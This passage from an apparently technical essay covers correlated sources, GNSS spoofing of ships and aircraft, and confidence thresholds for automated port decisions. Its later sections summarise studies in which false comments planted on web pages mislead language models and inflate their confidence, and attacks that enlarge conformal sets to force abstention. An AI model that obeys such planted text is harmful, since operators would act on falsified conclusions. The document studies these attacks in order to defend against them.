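When the sources share a common cause of false alarms, adding more sources of the same kind eventually lowers the probability of a real event slightly. The common cause always sets off every alarm, while each source sometimes misses a real event, so alarms from all ten of ten sources begin to favour the common cause as the explanation. If a fourth source that the common cause cannot affect also raised an alarm, the probability of a real event would rise from 63 to 97 per cent.

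The calculation assumes that the sources detect real events independently, but if they always detected or missed a real event together, the 63 per cent would rise only to about 65. The calculation also assumes that the common cause occurs at random and at a known rate, which is not true of an attack.

### The effective number of sources

For sources that report a quantity, a simple formula gives the number of independent sources that would be worth as much:

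effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If all the sources are equally precise and every pair has the same correlation, the average of n sources with correlated errors is as precise as the average of the smaller number of independent sources given by the formula.

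| Sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If ten websites forecast the wind at the port and their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5, together they are worth fewer than two independent forecasts. Adding more websites with the same correlation never raises the effective number above 1 ÷ r, which here is 2.

The formula can overstate the strength of evidence from several alarms. In the anchor example, false alarms from any two sources have a correlation of only about 0.1, which gives an effective number of 2.5. Yet three alarms with the common cause (63 per cent) are weaker evidence than two independent ones (78 per cent). A rare common cause hardly affects the average error, but it accounts for nearly all the cases where every source is wrong at once.

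### How sources come to share errors

Sources that share a supplier can look independent because they have different names. For example, the port's arrival notices and its AIS feed may both come from the same broadcasts.

A single physical cause can distort readings from different instruments at the same time, as a heater would have done with the temperature and humidity readings in Paris. Fog hides a ship from both a camera and a lookout. Two sensors that normally fail separately also become dependent when one attacker can reach both, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* assumed for a camera and a lidar.

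Software written by different people can still fail on the same inputs, so separate authorship does not guarantee independence. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million test cases. The programs were reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Professional teams might produce different rates of shared failure.

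Language models have a similar problem, partly because they learn from overlapping text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If the port used three models to read the same ambiguous email, their agreement would therefore be weak evidence that they had read it correctly.

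A system's own output can also come back to it as apparent evidence. Suppose the port puts the odds of a ship arriving by six at 1:1 and publishes six o'clock as its estimate. A tracking website displays the estimate, and the agent copies it into an arrival notice. If the port's software gives such a notice a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 4:1. After three rounds they reach 64:1, or over 98 per cent, without any new observation of the ship. A lineage record that names the upstream suppliers lets the software recognise its own estimate and exclude it.

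### Detecting copies by their mistakes

If two sources make the same unusual mistake, one has probably copied the other, or both have copied a third. Agreement on something true is weaker evidence of copying, because both sources may simply be right. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava turned this reasoning into a method in their 2009 paper *Integrating Conflicting Data*.

Suppose two agents each report arrival times that are correct 90 per cent of the time, and that there are 50 equally likely wrong values. If one agent copies, it does so for 80 per cent of its reports. The likelihood ratios in favour of copying are then:

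| What the two reports show | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct value | 0.81 | 0.882 | 1.09 |
| Same wrong value | 0.0002 | 0.080 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.19 | 0.038 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as about 70 shared correct values. The software can then give a suspected copy less weight when it counts votes. Dong and colleagues also have to estimate which values are correct. That estimate depends on which sources copy which, so their method alternates between the two estimates until they stop changing.

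The result depends on wrong values being varied. If most errors are the same mistake, such as reading local time as UTC, two independent agents will often both make it. A shared mistake can also come from a common cause instead of copying, but this makes no difference when counting votes.

A language model that summarises several reports may not discount copies at all. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 openly available models handle conflicting claims from different kinds of source. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individual people and social media. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, even though repetition adds no evidence. An attacker could exploit this by sending the port the same false arrival time in several emails. Software should therefore group reports by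 origin before the model reads them, and pass on each claim once with the number of separate origins.

### Combining sources when the overlap is unknown

A supplier may not reveal which data it uses, so the operator often can't calculate the correlation between two estimates. An ordinary Kalman filter treats them as independent. If it combines two copies of one position estimate with a standard deviation of 10 m, it reports a standard deviation of about 7 m, although the second copy adds no information.

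Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, avoids this false precision. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it computes:

1 ÷ P = ω ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) ÷ P₂

x = P × (ω x₁ ÷ P₁ + (1 − ω) x₂ ÷ P₂)

The software chooses the weight ω, a number between 0 and 1, to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. Because the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1, the method never counts the same information twice. For a single quantity, it keeps the more precise estimate. When the sources report positions, P becomes a table of variances, and the method can use each source in the directions where that source is more precise.

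Suppose two tracking services follow the same tanker. One is precise from east to west and the other from north to south, and both may use some of the same AIS data. The standard deviations are:

| | East to west | North to south |
|---|---|---|
| Service A | 5 m | 20 m |
| Service B | 20 m | 5 m |
| Combined as if independent | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| Covariance intersection, ω = 0.5 | 6.9 m | 6.9 m |

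The last row is less precise than the one above it, but it does not overstate the precision, whatever the correlation, as long as neither service understates its own uncertainty. If a false GNSS signal shifts a service's position estimate by several kilometres, the service still reports a standard deviation of 5 m, so covariance intersection protects against double counting but not against falsified data.

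### One receiver behind many screens

On a ship's bridge, the GNSS receiver commonly supplies position and time data to the electronic chart, the AIS transponder, the radar display and the clocks. A false signal therefore reaches all of them, and an officer who checks one screen against another is comparing data from the same receiver.

Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* describes a survey by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation, in which 212 of 271 respondents had experienced GNSS interference. They reported effects on these systems, among others:

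| System | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| GNSS receiver | 85% |
| AIS | 75% |
| Electronic chart | 70% |
| Radar | 51% |
| Distress and safety system | 35% |
| Satellite communications | 33% |
| VHF and MF/HF radio | 29% |

People who have had trouble are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the figures do not measure how common interference is. They are better evidence of how far one false or missing signal spreads. According to GPS World's *RIN report*, many of the affected systems, including radar, radios and speed logs, do not need GNSS for their main function. Manufacturers connected them to it anyway, which created an avoidable dependence.

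Some of these links are hard to notice. In a gCaptain forum discussion of the institute's report, *The Impacts of GNSS Interference on Maritime Safety*, one contributor explains that a gyrocompass may use speed and latitude from GNSS to correct its heading. Without that data it still works, with an error the contributor recalls as typically under 2 degrees. Others point out that without GNSS, a radar loses its chart and AIS layers, but its own echoes remain usable.

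### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

On 10 May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia*, sailing from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan to Jeddah, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals in the Red Sea. According to an article by the researcher Anna Raymaker (Georgia Tech, 2026), the ship had appeared to its navigators to jump hundreds of miles south and head in a new direction. Raymaker attributes the grounding to the crew's disorientation after this apparent jump. Salvage took more than five weeks.

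Reports differ on how certain the cause is. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* calls the spoofing suspected and notes that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed it. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global reached a firmer conclusion. The company's expert called the interference jamming but described spoofing.

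Several tracking companies reached similar conclusions, but they all analysed the ship's AIS broadcasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Evidence from other ships provides better support. Schuler writes that the UK Maritime Trade Operations centre (UKMTO) had received matching reports of GPS interference from several vessels in the Red Sea the day before. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) also found false tracks near Port Sudan from January 2025 that followed the same latitude as the *MSC Antonia*'s to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. The reported positions of the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 ships near it were displaced in this way on 21 January.

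This is a shared mistake of the kind that Dong and colleagues use to detect copying. Unrelated receiver faults would be very unlikely to produce it, so the ship's GNSS position was almost certainly false. The false position very plausibly caused the grounding, but this is less certain because it depends on what the crew believed and did, which AIS data does not record.

### The Gulf in 2026

During the war that began in February 2026, false GNSS signals affected so many ships in the Gulf that they also corrupted the data ships received about surrounding traffic. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* quotes Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, who thinks an experienced crew can recognise a false position and steer by sight and radar. He considers it more dangerous that each ship's AIS broadcasts its receiver's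 false position to other ships. A captain who knows the ship's true position may still see hundreds of other vessels in the wrong places on the chart.

The interference continued for months. An expert told the UK Parliament that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). Humphreys blames Iran for the spoofing in the strait, but his laboratory says in *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) that both sides are likely interfering, since Gulf states may be trying to divert drones.

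Companies that follow trade from AIS data received the same errors. Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War* that on 10 March ships near the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the strait but were not doing so. Someone counting tankers would have recorded false crossings. The tracking platform MarineTraffic exposed the error partly by comparing the tracks with the ships' reported headings. A heading normally comes from a compass, so a false GNSS signal can control the position in an AIS message while hardly affecting the heading.

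Shared errors can also produce records of events that never happened. Tracking software looks for ships that come close together at sea, because they may be transferring oil in breach of sanctions. Spoofing can place many ships at one false point, where each appears to meet all the others. Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis* reports that on 21 October the analysis company Windward counted 8,487 false meetings in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. Only 130 ships at one point would produce almost as many, because they form 8,385 pairs.

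A count collected separately from the tracking data gave a higher figure for traffic through the strait. In November, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) put daily crossings at roughly single figures to the low teens according to "independent tracking data", but at about 34 according to the US Navy's shipping coordinators, who counted only the crossings they assisted. The center's *Update 099 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) had shown a similar gap in September. Neither update explains the gap. One likely reason is that ships switched off AIS to avoid attack, and false positions may be another. In either case, a second tracking company that also relied on AIS would probably have confirmed the lower figure.

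### Many ships wrong at once

Ships' reliance on the same signals makes their agreement misleading, but it also helps reveal interference. A broken receiver usually affects one ship, while a false signal affects many at the same time and place. Three recent studies therefore search AIS records for errors shared by several ships.

Raymaker and colleagues examined broadcasts from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's movement and flagged positions more than 5 km from the prediction, speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. They counted an episode when at least 70 per cent of a ship's positions over 30 minutes failed these tests. They found 31 zones where several ships' jumps coincided. They consider the evidence for spoofing strong in 22 of them, and outside reports support 13 of those 22. One of the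 zones was the Strait of Hormuz, where the jumps occurred more than a year before the war.

The crews are unlikely to have agreed to broadcast false positions, because a typical zone included ships from 30 flag states. The filter flagged at most 1 per cent of ships in any of 22 busy ports without reported spoofing, so crowded waters alone do not seem to produce false zones.

Several ships can report wrong positions at the same time for reasons unrelated to GNSS. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) flagged an event only if the reported positions of at least two ships jumped from the same area, about 10 km in radius, to within about 10 m of each other. Their tool still flagged many events near Amsterdam that they attribute to data errors. One such error makes ships appear to jump back to the port they left, which looks like spoofing if it affects several ships from the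 same port.

Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, analyzed 966 million messages from 37,460 ships in Korean waters. Before comparing ships, they removed two kinds of error. In one, two ships use the same identity number, so a single ship seems to jump between two places. In the other, which affected about a third of the ships, equipment rebroadcasts an old message with a new time. After this cleaning, 5,242 ships still showed implausible movement at least once, but only 134 belonged to the 48 events in which several ships showed errors together in a way that fits spoofing.

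The Korean study also found 98 events in which messages from several ships stopped arriving at the same time, which jamming could cause. A failure at the receiving station would look the same, so Park and colleagues kept an event only if messages from outside the affected area continued to arrive. Any system can use this check when data from several sources stops at once.

On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump straight north, south, east or west. Raymaker and colleagues grade this as strong evidence of spoofing, but Winkel and colleagues discard jumps of this shape because an error in transmitting or decoding one coordinate also makes a ship appear to move along a single axis. Raymaker's team found the same pattern in public US data, so a fault at one data provider probably didn't cause it. An error could still have arisen before the messages reached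 either network, so I would want a radio measurement from the area before calling it spoofing.

All three methods test for large or sudden changes, so a signal that slowly drew several ships a few hundred metres off course could pass every test. AIS data alone also cannot show who transmitted the signal.

### What stays independent on a ship

The UK Hydrographic Office (2025), in guidance with the insurer The Shipowners' Club, recommends checking the GNSS position against measurements that the ship makes itself. It also warns that other ships' positions are probably false too, so a crew can't use their AIS tracks for confirmation. Each check has its own limits:

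| Check | Why a false GNSS signal doesn't control it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Depth under the ship against the charted depth | The echo sounder times sound reflected from the seabed | Says little where the seabed is flat |
| Radar distance to land | The radar times its own pulses | The chart layer on the same screen may use GNSS |
| Landmarks and buoys by sight | A person observes them directly | Needs visibility; buoys can drift |
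| Dead reckoning from heading and speed | It starts from an earlier position and adds the ship's movement | Errors grow; compass and speed log may use GNSS |

In dead reckoning, the crew estimates the ship's position from its last reliable one. After an hour at 12 knots, a heading error of 2 degrees puts the estimate about 780 m to one side. The estimate is then too inaccurate for a narrow channel but easily accurate enough to expose a jump of hundreds of miles in the reported position.

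The echo sounder measures depth without GNSS, so the officer can test the position GNSS reports by comparing the measured depth with the charted depth there. If the sounder shows 15 m where the chart shows 300 m, the ship is probably somewhere else. Matching depths are weaker evidence that the position is right, since many places have the same depth.

The port has an easier task because its radar stands at a fixed, surveyed point and measures distances to ships directly. But its inventory lists GNSS time as an upstream dependency, and a false time would attach correct distances to the wrong moment.

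### Testing for shared causes

An operator can begin by tracing each source upstream to see where its path meets another's. On a ship this means reading the wiring diagram, as the forum contributors advise. At the port it means asking each supplier where its data come from, and recording "unknown" if the supplier won't answer. Sources with unknown origins should count as dependent until there is evidence that they are separate. The trace should also include shared electricity, networks, clocks and software updates.

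Past errors can reveal links that the trace missed, provided the operator has cases in which the truth later became known. Suppose the port reviews 1,000 arrivals. The agents' notices were more than an hour wrong for 50 ships, and predictions from AIS were more than an hour wrong for 40. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong for about 50 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 2 ships. If both were in fact wrong for 20, the correlation is about 0.4, and the two sources together count as about 1.4 independent sources. Bad weather may explain some of the overlap, because it delays ships after both sources have made their estimates, but the port should still count the errors as shared.

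A record without joint false alarms becomes convincing only after many checks. If N checks without a real event have produced no joint false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ N, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out the common cause in the anchor example, which has a rate of 1 in 200, would take about 600 such checks. Confirming that the joint rate is as low as full independence implies would take about 24,000. No number of these checks would reveal a common cause that only an attacker would trigger.

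The most direct test is to disable one supplier and see what changes. A ship's crew can do this in open water with good visibility by disconnecting the GNSS receiver and noting which displays fail, freeze or raise an alarm. The port can do it on a copy of its software. If the arrival notices get worse when AIS stops, the agents were using AIS. The decline may take days to appear because people keep using old information.

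A device may switch to a backup when its GNSS input disappears but follow a false input without raising an alarm. The port should therefore test false signals as well as missing ones, by shifting the recorded positions a few kilometres on the copy of its software and checking which outputs move with them.

The port can then sort its sources into groups that share a cause and give each group one vote. AIS, the arrival notices and any ship-tracking website form one group. The radar forms a second if its clock has a backup that does not use GNSS. A pilot who can see the ship forms a third. Buying a second AIS feed would protect the port if the first provider failed or altered its data, but the port would still have three votes against a false GNSS signal.

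## Deciding how confident the system must be before it acts

Once the port knows which of its sources are independent, it can estimate how likely a conclusion is to be true. After three alarms that a tanker is dragging its anchor, the probability that it is dragging is 98.6 per cent if the sources are independent and 63 per cent if they share a common cause. Whether either probability is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

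### A threshold from costs

If p is the probability that the conclusion is true, the two choices have these average costs:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × cost of a false action

cost of not acting = p × cost of a missed action

Acting is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false action ÷ (cost of a false action + cost of a missed action)

Suppose the port's software can close the harbour on its own. A needless closure causes a loss of 20 units. If the software leaves the harbour open when the tanker is dragging, the controllers notice a few minutes later, and the delay causes an average loss of 1 unit. The software should therefore close the harbour only if the probability that the tanker is dragging is above 20 ÷ 21, or 95.2 per cent. At 98.6 per cent, the expected loss is 0.28 units from closing the harbour and 0.99 from leaving it open, so the software should close it. At 63 per cent, the expected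 loss is 7.4 units from closing it and 0.63 from leaving it open, so the software should leave it open.

Each action has its own threshold. In this table the costs are again invented:

| Action | Cost if false | Cost if missed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the harbour | 20 | 1 | 95.2% |
| Send a tug to stand by | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Call the ship by radio | 0.1 | 4 | 2.4% |

At 63 per cent the port should send a tug. A single alarm, which gives 16 per cent, is enough for a radio call.

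The people who bear these costs will often disagree about them. The terminals lose money when the harbour closes, while the tanker's insurer pays if it runs aground. They can calculate how large the disputed cost would have to be to change the decision. At 63 per cent, closing the harbour is worthwhile only if a missed action costs more than 20 × 0.37 ÷ 0.63, or about 12 units. If one party says 1 and another says 8, they don't need to resolve the dispute, because both figures are below 12 and the harbour should stay open either way.

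Waiting for more evidence can also do harm, and the same arithmetic shows when to wait. Suppose the port puts the probability at 63 per cent and could check a fourth source that does not share the common cause. If that source raises an alarm, the probability rises to 97 per cent and the port closes the harbour. If it does not, the harbour stays open. Averaged over both outcomes, checking reduces the expected loss by about 0.23 units compared with leaving the harbour open now. The port should therefore check if the delay adds less than that to the expected loss, which may not be the case when a tanker is half a mile from the rocks.

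### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

Many models report a confidence with each answer, and comparing that number directly with the threshold is tempting. It has to be a probability for this to make sense, which rules out scores made by adding fixed amounts, like the one for contacts around the *Bauza*. Even a well-calibrated confidence normally assumes that the inputs are genuine. The probability the port needs is:

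P(true) = P(true if genuine) × P(genuine) + P(true if falsified) × P(falsified)

Suppose a model is 99 per cent confident in its conclusion, there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has falsified the feed, and a conclusion from a falsified feed is right one time in ten. The probability that the conclusion is right is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 94.6 per cent, just below the threshold for closing the harbour. Even 100 per cent confidence would raise it only to 95.5 per cent.

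An attacker can also raise the system's confidence. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that choose an action and give its probability without writing out any reasoning. Each model answered 1,440 arithmetic questions from records on a synthetic web page. The researchers then left the records unchanged but added a comment to the page. The comment stated either a false answer or a false meaning for one of the records, such as that A stands for −2 when the page gives it as 2.

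Calibration was measured by sorting the answers into groups of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. The average gap was 2.6 percentage points on clean pages, 36.7 on pages with false answers, and 36.1 on pages with false meanings.

Raising the threshold made matters worse for one of the models, Jev 1.13:

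| Comment on the page | Answers accepted at 0.80 | Share wrong | Answers accepted at 0.95 | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,251 | 0.7% | 1,091 | 0.2% |
| False answer | 924 | 75% | 484 | 96% |
| False meaning | 700 | 84% | 350 | 91% |

The stricter threshold worked as intended on clean pages, but on falsified pages it removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. When the comments contained false answers, it removed 208 of the 228 correct answers but only 232 of the 696 wrong ones. The damage varied between models. For the newer Jev 1.14, false answers raised the calibration gap to only 6.9 points, although false meanings raised it to 52.8.

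These were text puzzles, and the attacker knew the correct answer to each, so the percentages do not apply to radar or GNSS. The port's arrival notices are more like the puzzles, since a language model reads them and the sender controls the text.

A little more computation considerably improved accuracy on falsified pages. On 48 of the tasks, with an instruction to weigh outside comments cautiously, OpenAI's Luna Decisions answered 38.5 per cent of these pages correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model, answered 95.8 per cent correctly after a short written reasoning step. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. Reasoning explains only part of the improvement, because GPT-6 Luna already answered 68.8 per cent correctly with reasoning switched off. The instruction alone was not a reliable defence, since in the full test it made false meanings more effective against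 three of the four models. A two-second delay doesn't matter for a berth plan, but it may be too long for a car that is about to brake.

Monitoring accuracy would not reveal attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answer. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) studies such attacks on graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines attacks that lower the confidence language models state in words. An attacker who wants the port to do nothing needs only to lower the system's confidence in a correct conclusion below the threshold. *CalCErt* (2026) offers a partial remedy for medical images by certifying mathematically how far calibration can deteriorate, but only for alterations up to a fixed size.

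### Models that decline to answer

Having a model abstain when its uncertainty is high protects the system only if falsified inputs make the model uncertain, and often they don't. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes tests on images of handwritten digits. Under the strongest alterations, a standard method for estimating uncertainty still accepted more than 60 to 70 per cent of the altered images. An improved method accepted fewer than 20 per cent. It makes several copies of each image, changed in ways that should not affect the answer, and raises its uncertainty estimate if the model's evidence differs between copies.

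That works because the alterations exploit a weakness in the model, and a small change to the image can disrupt them. A false ship position doesn't rely on such a weakness, so the model would probably treat every copy of it the same way, and the improved method would find no conflict.

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Suppose the port wants a range for arrival times that is right at least 90 per cent of the time:

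1. It takes 99 past arrivals that the forecasting model did not learn from.
2. It records how many minutes each forecast was wrong, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 90th error on the list, say 40 minutes.
4. It gives each new forecast a range of 40 minutes either way.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 99 old arrivals and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. It holds even if the forecasting model is poor, but the ranges will then be wide. The 90 per cent is an average over all ships, so the range may be right less often for small coasters and more often for tankers.

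An attack breaks exchangeability, because the 99 old forecasts were based on genuine data. The port can restore the guarantee if it knows how far the attacker can move a forecast. If the limit is 30 minutes, the port can widen its range from 40 to 70 minutes either way and still be right at least 90 per cent of the time, because the false forecast is at most 30 minutes from the one that genuine data would have given. If the attacker can move the forecast by six hours, the guarantee still holds with a range of 6 hours 40 minutes either way, but that range is too wide to be useful.

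Similar guarantees exist for more complicated models, but they differ in ways that matter to a buyer. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses a definition from Gendler and colleagues (2022), under which the coverage must hold for every alteration up to a stated size. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) guarantees slightly less than earlier methods. Those methods ensure that if the set for a genuine input contains the true answer, the set for the altered input does too, while this one ensures the promised coverage only on average. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) calibrate on examples they have attacked themselves. If the attack used for calibration has a suitable strength, coverage stays within a chosen tolerance over a range of later attack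 strengths, but not necessarily outside that range.

All of these need a limit on what the attacker can do, which the mathematics does not provide. A false GNSS signal can shift a ship's reported position by hundreds of miles. Comparing the signal with a genuine second source can sometimes provide the limit. Within range of the port's radar, a false shift of 200 m would fail even the loosest of the earlier tests nearly every time, and at 10 knots 200 m changes the arrival time by only about 40 seconds. Beyond radar range the port has no such limit, so it should not quote the 90 per cent figure there.

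### What to do below the threshold

A system that is not confident enough to act still has several choices.

| Response | At the port | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seek another source | Ask a pilot boat to look at the tanker | Takes time, and the new source may share the same cause |
| Widen the uncertainty | Keep the berth free for six hours instead of two | Ties up the berth |
| Fall back to a degraded mode | Keep scheduling, but without AIS positions | Slower and less precise |
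| Hand over to a person | Let the duty controller decide | The controller may be looking at the same false data |
| Take a reversible action | Send a tug to stand by, but not to tow | Costs something, and is not always available |

Handing a decision over to a person works best if the system also gives the reason for its doubt. A controller who reads "AIS and radar disagree by 400 m" knows to look out of the window, but wouldn't know that from "confidence 63 per cent". The software should also hand over before the last safe moment to act, so that the person has enough time to decide.

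Each of these responses carries some risk. On 14 May 2026, a medical plane crashed into a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people on board, during a military exercise that jammed GPS in the area. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026) describes the preliminary findings. Aviation authorities had warned pilots of the jamming beforehand. When the crew reported trouble, the controller gave them headings for an approach using the airport's ground-based landing system and got the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, and the jamming resumed shortly before the crash.

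Investigators have not determined the cause, and a retired airline pilot quoted in the article argues that losing GPS should not by itself bring down an aircraft. But the crew went through two fallbacks in a few minutes at night, and each gave them less help than the GPS approach they had lost. Any estimate of the harm from not acting should include what can go wrong in the fallback.

### Entering and leaving a degraded mode

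A system that stops and resumes using a feed at the same limit can switch back and forth. Suppose the port stops using AIS for scheduling when the feed's quality score falls below 0.70 and resumes when it rises above 0.70. Scores of 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.73 in successive minutes would switch the mode four times, and the controllers would have trouble keeping track of which rules applied. If the port resumes only above 0.90, the same scores switch it once. Engineers call the gap between the two limits hysteresis, and thermostats have it too.

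The reason for setting strict conditions for leaving degraded mode is stronger under attack. According to the NBAA (2024), an American business aviation association, some attackers first jam GPS and then send false positions. A navigation system that enters degraded mode when the signal disappears and leaves it as soon as a signal returns would then use the attacker's signal. The system should therefore leave degraded mode based on evidence that the attacker does not control, such as ten minutes of agreement between AIS and the port's radar.

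Equipment may also keep making errors after the genuine signal returns. According to a summary of an industry group's work on GPS spoofing, published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, an aircraft's ground proximity warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS returns. Similarly, after its sixth false reading, the tanker's filter would have rejected a genuine one. Before leaving the degraded mode, the system should reset any estimate that the false data may have shifted.

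A strict rule for leaving the degraded mode lets an attacker keep the system there with brief, repeated interference. If the port requires ten minutes of agreement between sources before it resumes normal operation, a few seconds of jamming every nine minutes will keep it in the degraded mode all day. Applying that mode only to decisions that use the doubtful feed reduces the damage but does not eliminate it.

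### When the attacker wants an alarm

The main objection to caution is that an attacker can exploit it. An attacker who cannot make the port act wrongly may still be able to trigger its checks until the port stops working or the controllers ignore the warnings.

Checks raise false alarms even when nobody is attacking. If a port runs 10,000 checks a day and each has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it gets 10 false alarms a day. With one real attack every 100 days, the controllers see about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. At six minutes per alarm, they spend an hour a day on false alarms. An attacker who provokes 90 more alarms a day raises the total to ten hours, and those extra alarms are correct, because somebody really has falsified the data.

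In an airliner, a ground proximity warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. If a false GNSS signal places the aircraft near a mountain, the system sounds a pull-up warning, even if the aircraft is cruising safely over flat land. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt (2026) cites an estimate that GPS interference affects about 900 flights a day. Ron Hay, the president of an international pilots' federation, told her that pilots are coming to treat the warnings as normal and that he fears they will lose trust in safety systems. Pilots sometimes silence the terrain alarm with a switch.

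Spoofing has not declined since the problem became widely known. Obozrevatel's *Цифровая ловушка*, which relays an article in The Telegraph, reports 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same date in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Each figure covers a single day, so the dip in 2025 may mean little. The experts in that article think spoofing is unlikely to cause a crash, but consider one more plausible over mountains.

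Comparing the harm from each error explains why crews should not simply ignore the terrain warning. If flying into a mountain is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, crews should climb whenever the probability of real danger is above about 0.01 per cent. A long run of false warnings does not bring the probability that low, but flying high enough can, because an aircraft at 11,000 m is above every mountain on Earth. Under guidance from the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), the industry group whose findings ICAO published, crews may therefore switch off the system's forward-looking terrain function at cruising altitude if their airline has approved the procedure.

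Thai PBS World's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots* quotes a manager at a European airline who says that crews must carry out the emergency manoeuvre at the first alarm, even when they quickly recognise it as false. If the alarm sounds again and their analysis has found no danger, they turn off the warning system, because other systems that detect danger remain active. Turning it off is reasonable at cruising altitude but much riskier near the ground, because a second false alarm is little evidence that a third will be false, and a crew that silenced the system has to remember to switch it back on. False alarms are expensive even when the crew responds well. The RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* (2025) reports that one airliner stayed on the ground for a week after such a warning.

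If a system abstains whenever its conformal set is large, an attacker who can enlarge the set can make the system abstain at will. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper, formulates an attack that alters an image to make the set as large as possible. A set that contains every possible answer still meets the guarantee of including the correct one, but it gives no information about which answer that is.

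The port can make it less rewarding for an attacker to force the system to stop. It can combine alarms that probably have the same cause, so that one false GNSS signal affecting 20 ships produces one alarm instead of 20. It can stop only the decisions that depend on a doubtful source. When it sets its thresholds, it can also treat a forced stop as a missed action and count all the harm that results. Stopping and calling a person is not always the safe choice, because an extortionist may want the harbour closed for a day. Even with these measures, an attacker could still use false data to trigger a stop, as long as the system is able to stop for real problems.

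### Two kinds of sensor before an irreversible act

When an act is irreversible, taking it wrongly may do so much harm that the threshold approaches 100 per cent. As the anchor example showed, adding sources of the same kind cannot raise the probability that far, but adding one that does not share their common cause of error raises it sharply. This is why the system should require two physically different kinds of sensor, a rule illustrated by the history of nuclear warning systems.

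On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, wrongly showed a large Soviet missile attack. Crews for land-based missiles went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. After six minutes, with no satellite data to confirm the attack, leaders decided against retaliation. According to the organisation's article *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had put a training tape simulating an attack into a NORAD computer. UPI (2019) attributes the mistake to a lieutenant colonel instead.

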